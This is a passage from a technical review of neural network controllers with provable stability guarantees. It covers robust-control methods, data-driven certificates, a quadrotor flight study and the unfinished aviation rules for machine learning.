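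Conversely, any stabilising controller can be written in this form, because it responds to disturbances through a stable map that can serve as R. Saccani and colleagues use a version of this result for nonlinear plants, in which the form produces all the stabilising controllers and no others. Searching over R therefore excludes no stabilising controller, although a finite network can represent only some choices of R. An unstable plant first needs a base controller that stabilises it. Junnarkar and colleagues cite two 2023 papers in which Ruigang Wang, Nicholas Barbara and colleagues train controllers of this kind by unconstrained gradient descent.

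This stability guarantee holds only if the model matches the tank. If the tank's real coefficient is 0.3 while the model uses 0.5, the prediction is wrong by 0.2 times the previous state. That error enters d̂, so R is in a feedback loop again, and the loop with u = −q·d̂ is unstable for every q above 3.5. The small-gain theorem gives a limit on R's gain that covers every coefficient from 0.3 to 0.7. The prediction error is at most 0.2 times the state, and the tank's gain is at most 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.33, so the loop is stable for every R with a gain below 1/(0.2 × 3.33) = 1.5. A recurrent equilibrium network with γ = 1.49 meets this limit for every value of its parameters, so training needs no further check for this kind of model error.

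### Networks of controllers

Saccani and colleagues extended the idea to groups of machines that can communicate only with their neighbours. Each machine has its own recurrent equilibrium network, which receives the machine's local disturbance estimate and signals from neighbouring networks. Even if every network is stable, signals passing between them could build up. They therefore derived a formula that sets each network's gain limit from the pattern of connections and one more unrestricted parameter per network. The whole system is then stable for any values of the unrestricted parameters, again provided that the plant model is exact and the plant is already stable.

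The formula excludes some stable combinations. For example, if two networks each add the other's output to their own input, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop is stable whenever the product of their gains is below one. The formula keeps each gain below about 0.71, so the product never exceeds 0.5.

The example is a simulated group of four vehicles with friction. A simple base controller steers each vehicle to its destination and maintains the spacing, and the trained networks add corrections. The vehicles hold their formation while passing obstacles and avoiding each other. The theorem guarantees stability but not collision avoidance. Training can discourage collisions through the cost function, which may be any differentiable function of the states and actions.

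### Correcting each action

In 2021 Donti and colleagues placed the guarantee in the controller's output layer, which projects each action onto a set of robustly stabilising actions. For the tank with a coefficient between 0.3 and 0.7, one can require that V = x² fall to 81 per cent of its value or less at every step, as it did under the controller with k = 1.2. The next state is ax + u, and it must lie between −0.9x and 0.9x for every permitted a. When x is positive, this means

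−1.2x ≤ u ≤ 0.2x.

If the network asks for −1.4x, the layer applies −1.2x. If it asks for −0.8x, the layer changes nothing.

The proof does not depend on the network's neurons, so it holds for a network of any size, even one with badly chosen weights. This avoids the heaviest computation in the other methods. However, the controller must compute a projection at every time step while the plant is running, which requires the full state. With one action, the projection only applies an upper and a lower limit, but with several actions it is a small optimisation problem.

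The designer also has to choose V beforehand. The layer blocks any action that would raise V, even if a brief rise would let the loop settle faster. An actuator limit can leave no permitted action, as in the heated tank once the deviation exceeds 5. The guarantee then holds only inside a region that the designer has to establish separately.

### Training the certificate too

A fixed V can be a poor choice for the controller that training eventually produces. In their 2026 work on adversarial training, Junnarkar and colleagues trained V along with the controller. They wrote it as

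V(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + c·tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))),

where ψ is a second neural network and c is 0.5 or 0.25. V is then always zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, but its level sets need not be ellipsoids.

The training loss penalises violations of the required inequality at random points, violations at the worst points a gradient search can find, and high values of V at selected states around the edge of the region that was provable at the start. The last penalty helps the region grow. Whenever the search finds no violation for several rounds, the method uses simulation to choose a larger region to try next.

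The plant was a pendulum again, with a motor whose limit of 0.75 Nm is only 2 per cent more than the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller had two memory variables and eight ReLU neurons. In one experiment, the certificate had to bound the gain from disturbances of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. In the other, it had to prove stability when the actual torque could differ from the command by up to 25 per cent. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular speed, with the total computing time in brackets:

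| Method | Bounded gain | Stability with uncertain torque |
|---|---|---|
| LMI, initial controller and V | 0.16 (2 seconds) | 0.80 (2 seconds) |
| Bound propagation, same controller and V | 8.2 (9 minutes) | 6.0 (21 minutes) |
| Bound propagation after training V | 10.8 (36 minutes) | 7.1 (106 minutes) |
| Bound propagation after training both | 12.5 (32 minutes) | 8.1 (115 minutes) |

The area in the first column increases 78-fold, but it had already grown 51-fold before any training. The earlier increase came from calculating the values of the sine function and the motor's limit directly instead of using sector bounds. The LMI test also kept the initial quadratic V, and searching for a better one might have narrowed the gap. Training V and the controller then enlarged the area by 52 per cent in one experiment and 35 per cent in the other. Training the controller as well as V accounts for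 only about 15 per cent.

For the bounded-gain controller, Junnarkar and colleagues found no counterexamples until the area reached 13.1, so a perfect check of the same V could certify an area only about 5 per cent larger. But they chose the box for the final check by sampling states inside the region and adding a small margin. The check would miss any part of the region that extended beyond the samples by more than that margin. Like other box-by-box checks, it also leaves out a tiny ball around the equilibrium.

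These times come from a desktop computer with a high-end graphics processor, for a box with only five dimensions: two plant states, two controller states and one disturbance or uncertain signal. The experiments were designed to maximize the certified area, and no reward is reported, so the results don't show how much performance would be lost by requiring the guarantee.

### Training first, with a gate at the end

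Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, kept the certificate outside the main training loop. Their implicit neural controllers have no memory:

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d.

The equation for the neurons' outputs η has exactly one solution if the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than one. After each training step, the method replaces any row that breaks this limit with the nearest permitted row. This calculation is simple and needs no SDP. The limit guarantees that the controller always defines an action, but not that the action stabilises the plant.

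After training, the designer uses an LMI to test the fixed controller for stability or for an upper bound on its cost. If the test fails, the designer can retrain with a penalty on the violation, change the network, or start again from a certified linear controller. A controller that passes has the same guarantee however the designer found it. Calafiore and El Ghaoui call the procedure a heuristic because it may never produce a controller that passes.

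Their fully certified example uses the unstable plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and two neurons that feed into each other. The activation is a leaky ReLU that halves negative inputs. Its slope never falls below 0.5, so the sector bound excludes a network whose output is always zero. This makes a global proof possible for the unstable plant, as long as the actuator has no limit. The certificate bounds the total cost by 1.30 times the square of the starting state, while the exact multiple is 1.07. Removing the connections between the neurons raises the exact multiple only to 1.08. The weights did not come from an optimiser, so the example tests the certificate but not the cycle of training and checking.

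The paper also proves that a network can beat every linear controller on one constrained problem. The plant is x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), the action must stay between −1 and 1, and the starting state is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The cost is the expected sum of the squared states. A linear controller's first action is a straight-line function of the starting state, and it must respect the limit over the whole interval. Its slope can therefore be no steeper than −1, which leaves at least half of the deviation after one step. A network with two ReLU neurons can instead compute

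u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1),

which equals −1.5x for small deviations and levels off at −1 or +1 for large ones. It removes every deviation within two steps. Its cost is 0.361, while no linear controller can do better than 0.417, even with a memory. The network keeps its advantage if the cost also includes a small penalty on effort.

In a second example, which has two states, a similar controller had an average cost of about 1.36 over 200,000 random starting states, compared with 3.35 for the best linear gain that a dense search found. This result is a simulation estimate and has no certificate. In both examples, the winning network is a linear controller whose command is clipped at the actuator's limit. The comparison requires the linear controllers to stay within that limit without clipping. An engineer who let the linear controller saturate would get the same performance as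 the network.

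## 2020 to 2026: from a proof about a model to a machine in use

Engineers use "certify" in two senses. In the mathematical sense, used so far, it means proving something about every model in a set. In the regulatory sense, it means that an authority approves a product for use after examining evidence about how its makers developed and tested it. A controller can be certified in one sense but not the other. A proof may support an application for approval, but somebody still has to show that the machine belongs to the set of models the proof covers.

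### What a certificate takes for granted

The tank from the first section has a certificate for the controller u = −1.2 tanh(x), which covers every coefficient a between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose the real coefficient is exactly 0.5, in the middle of the range, but the computer is slower than expected and applies each action one step late. The loop is then

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 1.2 tanh(x(t−1)).

Near zero, the delayed loop has the characteristic polynomial z² − 0.5z + 1.2, whose roots both have magnitude √1.2, or about 1.095. Small deviations therefore grow by nearly 10 per cent per step, and the temperature eventually swings about 0.9 to either side of its target. The proof is correct, but it covers only loops in which each action depends on the current temperature, and the delay breaks that assumption. A wider range for a would not have helped, because the delayed loop is unstable near zero for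 every value of a. An engineer who suspected the delay could have included it in the set, and would then have had to keep k below 1.

The certificate also assumes the controller receives the true temperature. If the thermometer reads 0.5 too high, the tank with a = 0.5 settles about 0.35 below its target.

The controller's computer rounds its numbers, which has much the same effect as a small sensor error. The solver that finds the certificate also rounds, so a matrix that passes its test for negative definiteness may not quite be negative definite. In the tank's linear matrix inequality (LMI) with k = 1.4, the determinant was 0.0224, which is far too large to be the result of rounding. A determinant of 10⁻¹² would be less convincing. Engineers can recheck the solver's answer in exact fractions, which is usually much easier than finding it.

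### Where the bounds come from

A certificate needs a range for each uncertain quantity, and for most machines the range has to come from measurements. System identification is the name for fitting a model to recorded inputs and outputs. Suppose the tank obeys

x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + e(t),

where the noise e is never larger than 0.05. With the heater off, the temperature deviation goes from 1 to 0.52 in one step, so a must lie between 0.47 and 0.57. In a second experiment it goes from 5 to 2.48, which narrows the range to between 0.486 and 0.506. The larger deviation is more informative because the same noise is a smaller fraction of it.

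Model validation compares the resulting set with recordings that the engineer did not use for fitting. If a new run goes from 8 to 4.4, then a must lie between 0.544 and 0.556, which does not overlap with the earlier range, so some assumption is wrong. The noise may be larger than 0.05, or the tank may lose heat differently when it is far from its target. If the ranges had overlapped, the data would have been consistent with the set but would not have proved the bound.

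The procedure can fail if the assumed noise bound is wrong. Suppose a is 0.5 but the noise can reach 0.2. A run that starts at 1 may then go to 0.7, and an engineer who trusts the limit of 0.05 concludes that a lies between 0.65 and 0.75. A certificate for that range does not cover the real tank.

When a control loop has several states and a neural network, the engineer has to identify a model, bound its error and then run a robust stability test. Zhang, Coulson and Xu argue in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* that identification adds errors that are difficult to quantify and to account for in the stability certificate. Their 2026 method computes the certificate directly from a recorded trajectory.

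### A proof from three time steps

The method relies on the plant being linear. If an engineer has recorded enough different combinations of state and action, every other combination is a weighted sum of these, and the next state is the same weighted sum of the recorded next states. Take two recorded steps of the tank, without noise:

| State x | Action u | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
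| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

Subtracting half of the first row from the second predicts what happens from x = 0 with u = 1. This gives a predicted next state of 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, which is correct, and the calculation does not use the plant's equation.

Zhang and colleagues make the same substitution in the LMI that Yin and colleagues derived for a known plant, replacing the plant's matrices with recorded states and actions and keeping the local sector bounds on the neurons. For a plant with n states and m actions, the test uses n + m recorded time steps, whose state-action vectors must be linearly independent. Without noise, the LMI is no larger than the original and gives the same guarantee.

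With noise, many plants could have produced the same recording. Zhang and colleagues collect the unknown noise values in a matrix E and assume that

EQEᵀ < R,

where Q and R are known positive definite matrices. If Q is the identity, this limits the total energy of the noise over the recording. For the tank, let b be the unknown factor that multiplies u, and let the squares of the two noise values add up to less than 0.01. The plants that fit the table above then satisfy

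(0.5 − a)² + (1.25 − 0.5a − b)² < 0.01.

The set of plants is the inside of an ellipse centred on the true values, a = 0.5 and b = 1. Within it, a ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from about 0.89 to 1.11. The S-procedure brings the noise limit into the LMI with one extra weight. A solution gives one Lyapunov function that works for every plant in the set.

They tested the method in simulation on the pendulum and 64-neuron controller from Yin and colleagues, using three steps of 0.02 seconds each. The certified region had an area of 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with noise, a loss of about 20 per cent. But the noise was very small. The squared errors in the angle, added over the three steps, could not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁷, so no single error could exceed about 0.0007 radians, or 0.04 degrees. The result does not show how quickly the region shrinks as the noise grows.

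The data also came from a linear model of the pendulum. Yin and colleagues had included the difference between sin θ and θ as an uncertainty, but the data-driven test does not account for it separately. If a real plant is nonlinear, the noise bound must also cover the nonlinearity throughout the certified region, not only along the recorded data.

Another difficulty is that a working controller produces uninformative data. Under the linear controller u = −kx, every recorded pair of state and action is a multiple of (1, −k). The data therefore determine only a − bk, the factor by which the loop multiplies each deviation, not a and b separately. A tanh network has nearly the same problem because it is almost linear near its equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues note that a suitable experiment without the controller can supply the minimum number of informative steps. They leave weaker requirements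 on the length and richness of the data to future work.

For linear controllers, a related method needs only recordings of the plant's inputs and outputs, not its full state. *Data-Driven Stabilization of Continuous-Time LTI Systems from Noisy Input-Output Data* (Bosso, Borghesi and colleagues, 2025) allows noise in both the plant and the measurements. It too requires a known bound on the noise energy, and gives guidelines for computing one.

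Data collected during operation can also show when a machine has left its certified set. For the tank, the controller could calculate (x(t+1) − u(t))/x(t) at each step, allow for noise, and raise an alarm if the result leaves the range from 0.3 to 0.7. For controllers whose inner workings are unknown, *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2025) instead trains candidate Lyapunov functions on recorded trajectories, using a 2024 incident on an SAS flight as its case study. A candidate that decreases along every recorded trajectory is useful for monitoring, but it proves stability only if someone also shows that it decreases at the states between and beyond the recorded ones.

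### Controllers that see through a camera

Most of the certificates described so far assume that the controller receives the state or a known linear function of it, but a camera provides neither. The image of a runway depends on the aircraft's position, the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens, and no equation describes all of this. Box-by-box checking does not help either, because even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image gives the controller 10,000 inputs, and most combinations of pixel values do not show a possible scene.

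One reply is to leave the image out of the proof. The perception software turns each image into an estimate of the state, and the proof treats the estimate as the true state plus an error of limited size. If the tank's controller receives x + e, with e never larger than ε, its action is wrong by at most 1.2ε, and

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.9|x(t)| + 1.2ε.

The deviation therefore ends up within 12ε of zero. With ε = 0.05, the certificate guarantees that the temperature eventually stays within 0.6 of its target. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hsieh and others that verifies controllers with camera-based perception by replacing the perception system with an approximate abstraction, a simpler description of it.

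The difficulty is then finding a value for ε, which has to come from tests on images. Those tests provide little evidence about unusual scenes, and perception errors can be large. Software that mistakes a taxiway for the runway, for example, may be wrong by hundreds of metres.

Robust control handles missing measurements much better than wrong ones. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers observers, which estimate a plant's state from partial measurements, and extends its training method to recurrent controllers that receive only an output y = Cx. The method first trains the controller without the full LMI, then refines it with the kind of projection described in the previous section, which reduces the number of computationally demanding semidefinite programs to solve. The final controller has an LMI certificate that can cover errors in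 the plant model. But the certificate requires y = Cx to hold exactly, with a known matrix C, so it does not cover measurements from a camera.

### Controllers that keep learning

A proof about fixed weights does not cover a controller whose weights change in use, as Kretchmar made clear by distinguishing static from dynamic stability. Newer methods solve only part of this problem. Some networks in the previous section have a gain limit γ that holds for every setting of their parameters, but only while those parameters stay fixed, so the limit does not guarantee safety while the network learns.

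The controller with one memory variable, z(t+1) = αz(t) + βy(t), has a gain of |β|/(1 − |α|). If α = 0 and β = γ when a single pulse of size 1 arrives, the memory then holds the value γ. Learning then changes the settings to α = 0.99 and β = 0.01γ. Both settings have a gain of exactly γ, but with the new one the memory loses only 1 per cent per step, so the output runs through γ, 0.99γ, 0.98γ and so on. The square root of the output's energy is about 7.1γ, whereas a gain of γ would limit it to γ, so a small-gain proof that relied on that gain no longer holds.

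Kretchmar's certified weight ranges allow the weights to change during learning, but they require many repeated proofs. An output layer that corrects each action, like that of Donti and colleagues, avoids this repetition. Its limits on the action do not depend on the weights, so the Lyapunov function falls at every step even if a learning algorithm changes every weight between steps. But the layer relies on a known range for the plant, which may soon be out of date if the controller is learning because the plant is changing.

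### A drone in the wind

Nearly all the certified neural network controllers in the previous sections ran only in simulation. The early hardware trials in Leuven and Colorado used controllers that were linear or did not learn.

Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, flew a learned controller on a quadrotor drone. A conventional controller steers the drone along a planned trajectory. A recurrent equilibrium network, in the Youla arrangement from the previous section, adds a correction to the commanded acceleration. The network also receives the planned trajectory. They trained it in simulation on about 100,000 trajectories, with random forces of up to 20 N pushing the drone.

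They prove that the loop is contracting, meaning that any two runs with the same inputs approach each other exponentially fast, and that the tracking error stays bounded. The proof makes several assumptions:

- the model inside the controller is exact;
- the controller measures the full state;
- outside disturbances are bounded and do not depend on the state;
- the conventional controller already makes the loop contracting by itself.

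Pries and Ryll overstate the guarantees by calling them "universal". Air resistance depends on the drone's speed, so it is a model error rather than a permitted disturbance. With model errors, the network's Lipschitz constant must be limited, and Pries and Ryll refer to other work for the details.

In simulation, they compared three controllers on 30 trajectories that were feasible for the undisturbed drone. One was the conventional controller without the network. Another was nonlinear model predictive control, which plans the next second of flight by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The table shows how many of the flights ended in a crash:

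| Change to the simulated drone | Conventional | Predictive | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more air resistance | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% less mass | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| 30% more mass | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| Outside force of 10 N | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside force of 15 N | 7% | 27% | 3% |

The last row corresponds to two crashes with the conventional controller, eight with the predictive one and one with the network. One crash fewer than the conventional controller is weak evidence that the network is safer. The tracking errors are more convincing. Under the 15 N force, the average error in the flights that did not crash was 0.34 m with the network, 0.65 m with the conventional controller and 0.71 m with the predictive one.

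The single crash with the network also shows a gap between the theorem and the real drone. Pries and Ryll do not analyse the crash, but the likeliest explanation is that the drone needed more thrust than its rotors could produce. The proof seems to cover the constant 15 N force, which is bounded and does not depend on the state, but that force is about twice the drone's weight, and the four rotors together can produce at most 34 N. On a fast trajectory, the drone may need more thrust than that to resist the force, and the conventional controller may then no longer be contracting.

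They then flew a real drone along a racing trajectory in strong wind, with no further training. The learned controller followed the path more closely than the other two. Instruments in the arena measured the drone's position accurately, so the flight did not test the assumption about sensing. The result is good evidence that a controller of this design can move from simulation to hardware, but one flight along one trajectory provides very little evidence about how rare failures would be.

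### What aviation authorities ask for

A regulator has to consider the sensors, the computer, the maintenance and the crew as well as the control law. A safety argument is one way to organise these concerns. It divides the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. AMLAS is a method for building such arguments about networks trained by supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. A stability certificate could support one claim in such an argument, and evidence from identification and validation would have to support the claim that the certificate's assumptions hold.

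The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing new rules for machine learning in aviation but has not finalized any of them. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

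EASA has also published guidance in a series of concept papers. According to EASA (2026), the latest draft, published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may not be present during the operation. Engineers used reinforcement learning to train many of the controllers in the previous sections, so the guidance has only just begun to cover them.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it expects from applicants. They should define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their training data represent those conditions, and test the system in normal, abnormal and extreme cases. They should also show that the trained model is robust and generalises to new data, and monitor it in service. The paper does not mention proofs of closed-loop stability, but several of its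 questions concern assumptions that a stability certificate also relies on, such as the limits of the operating conditions and the detection of changes after deployment.

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also studied formal methods, which prove properties of software or models by logic and computation. Their *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that such methods can assess the stability and robustness of machine-learning models against some of the concept paper's objectives, but it does not recommend particular methods or tools. "Stability" here refers to the learning algorithm and the trained model, so a network can be stable in EASA's sense and still destabilise an aircraft. A robust control certificate instead concerns the loop that the model forms with a plant.

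An applicant can therefore propose a stability proof as evidence but cannot yet look up how much it would count. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but gives no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Past experience suggests that a proof would not replace other evidence. The flight control specialists who assessed μ-analysis in the GARTEUR project liked its guarantees but found it too conservative for final clearance.

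An industry standard is also unfinished. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on machine learning. By August 2025, the committee had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, and planned to publish its development standard, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

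The first approved uses of machine learning in aviation are likely to be in tasks other than control. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the head of EASA's AI programme thought a system for detecting other air traffic might be certified early in 2026. Such a system does not steer the aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes AI in commercial aviation as still limited to supporting decisions. None of these accounts reports that an aircraft with a neural network controller was approved using a stability proof.
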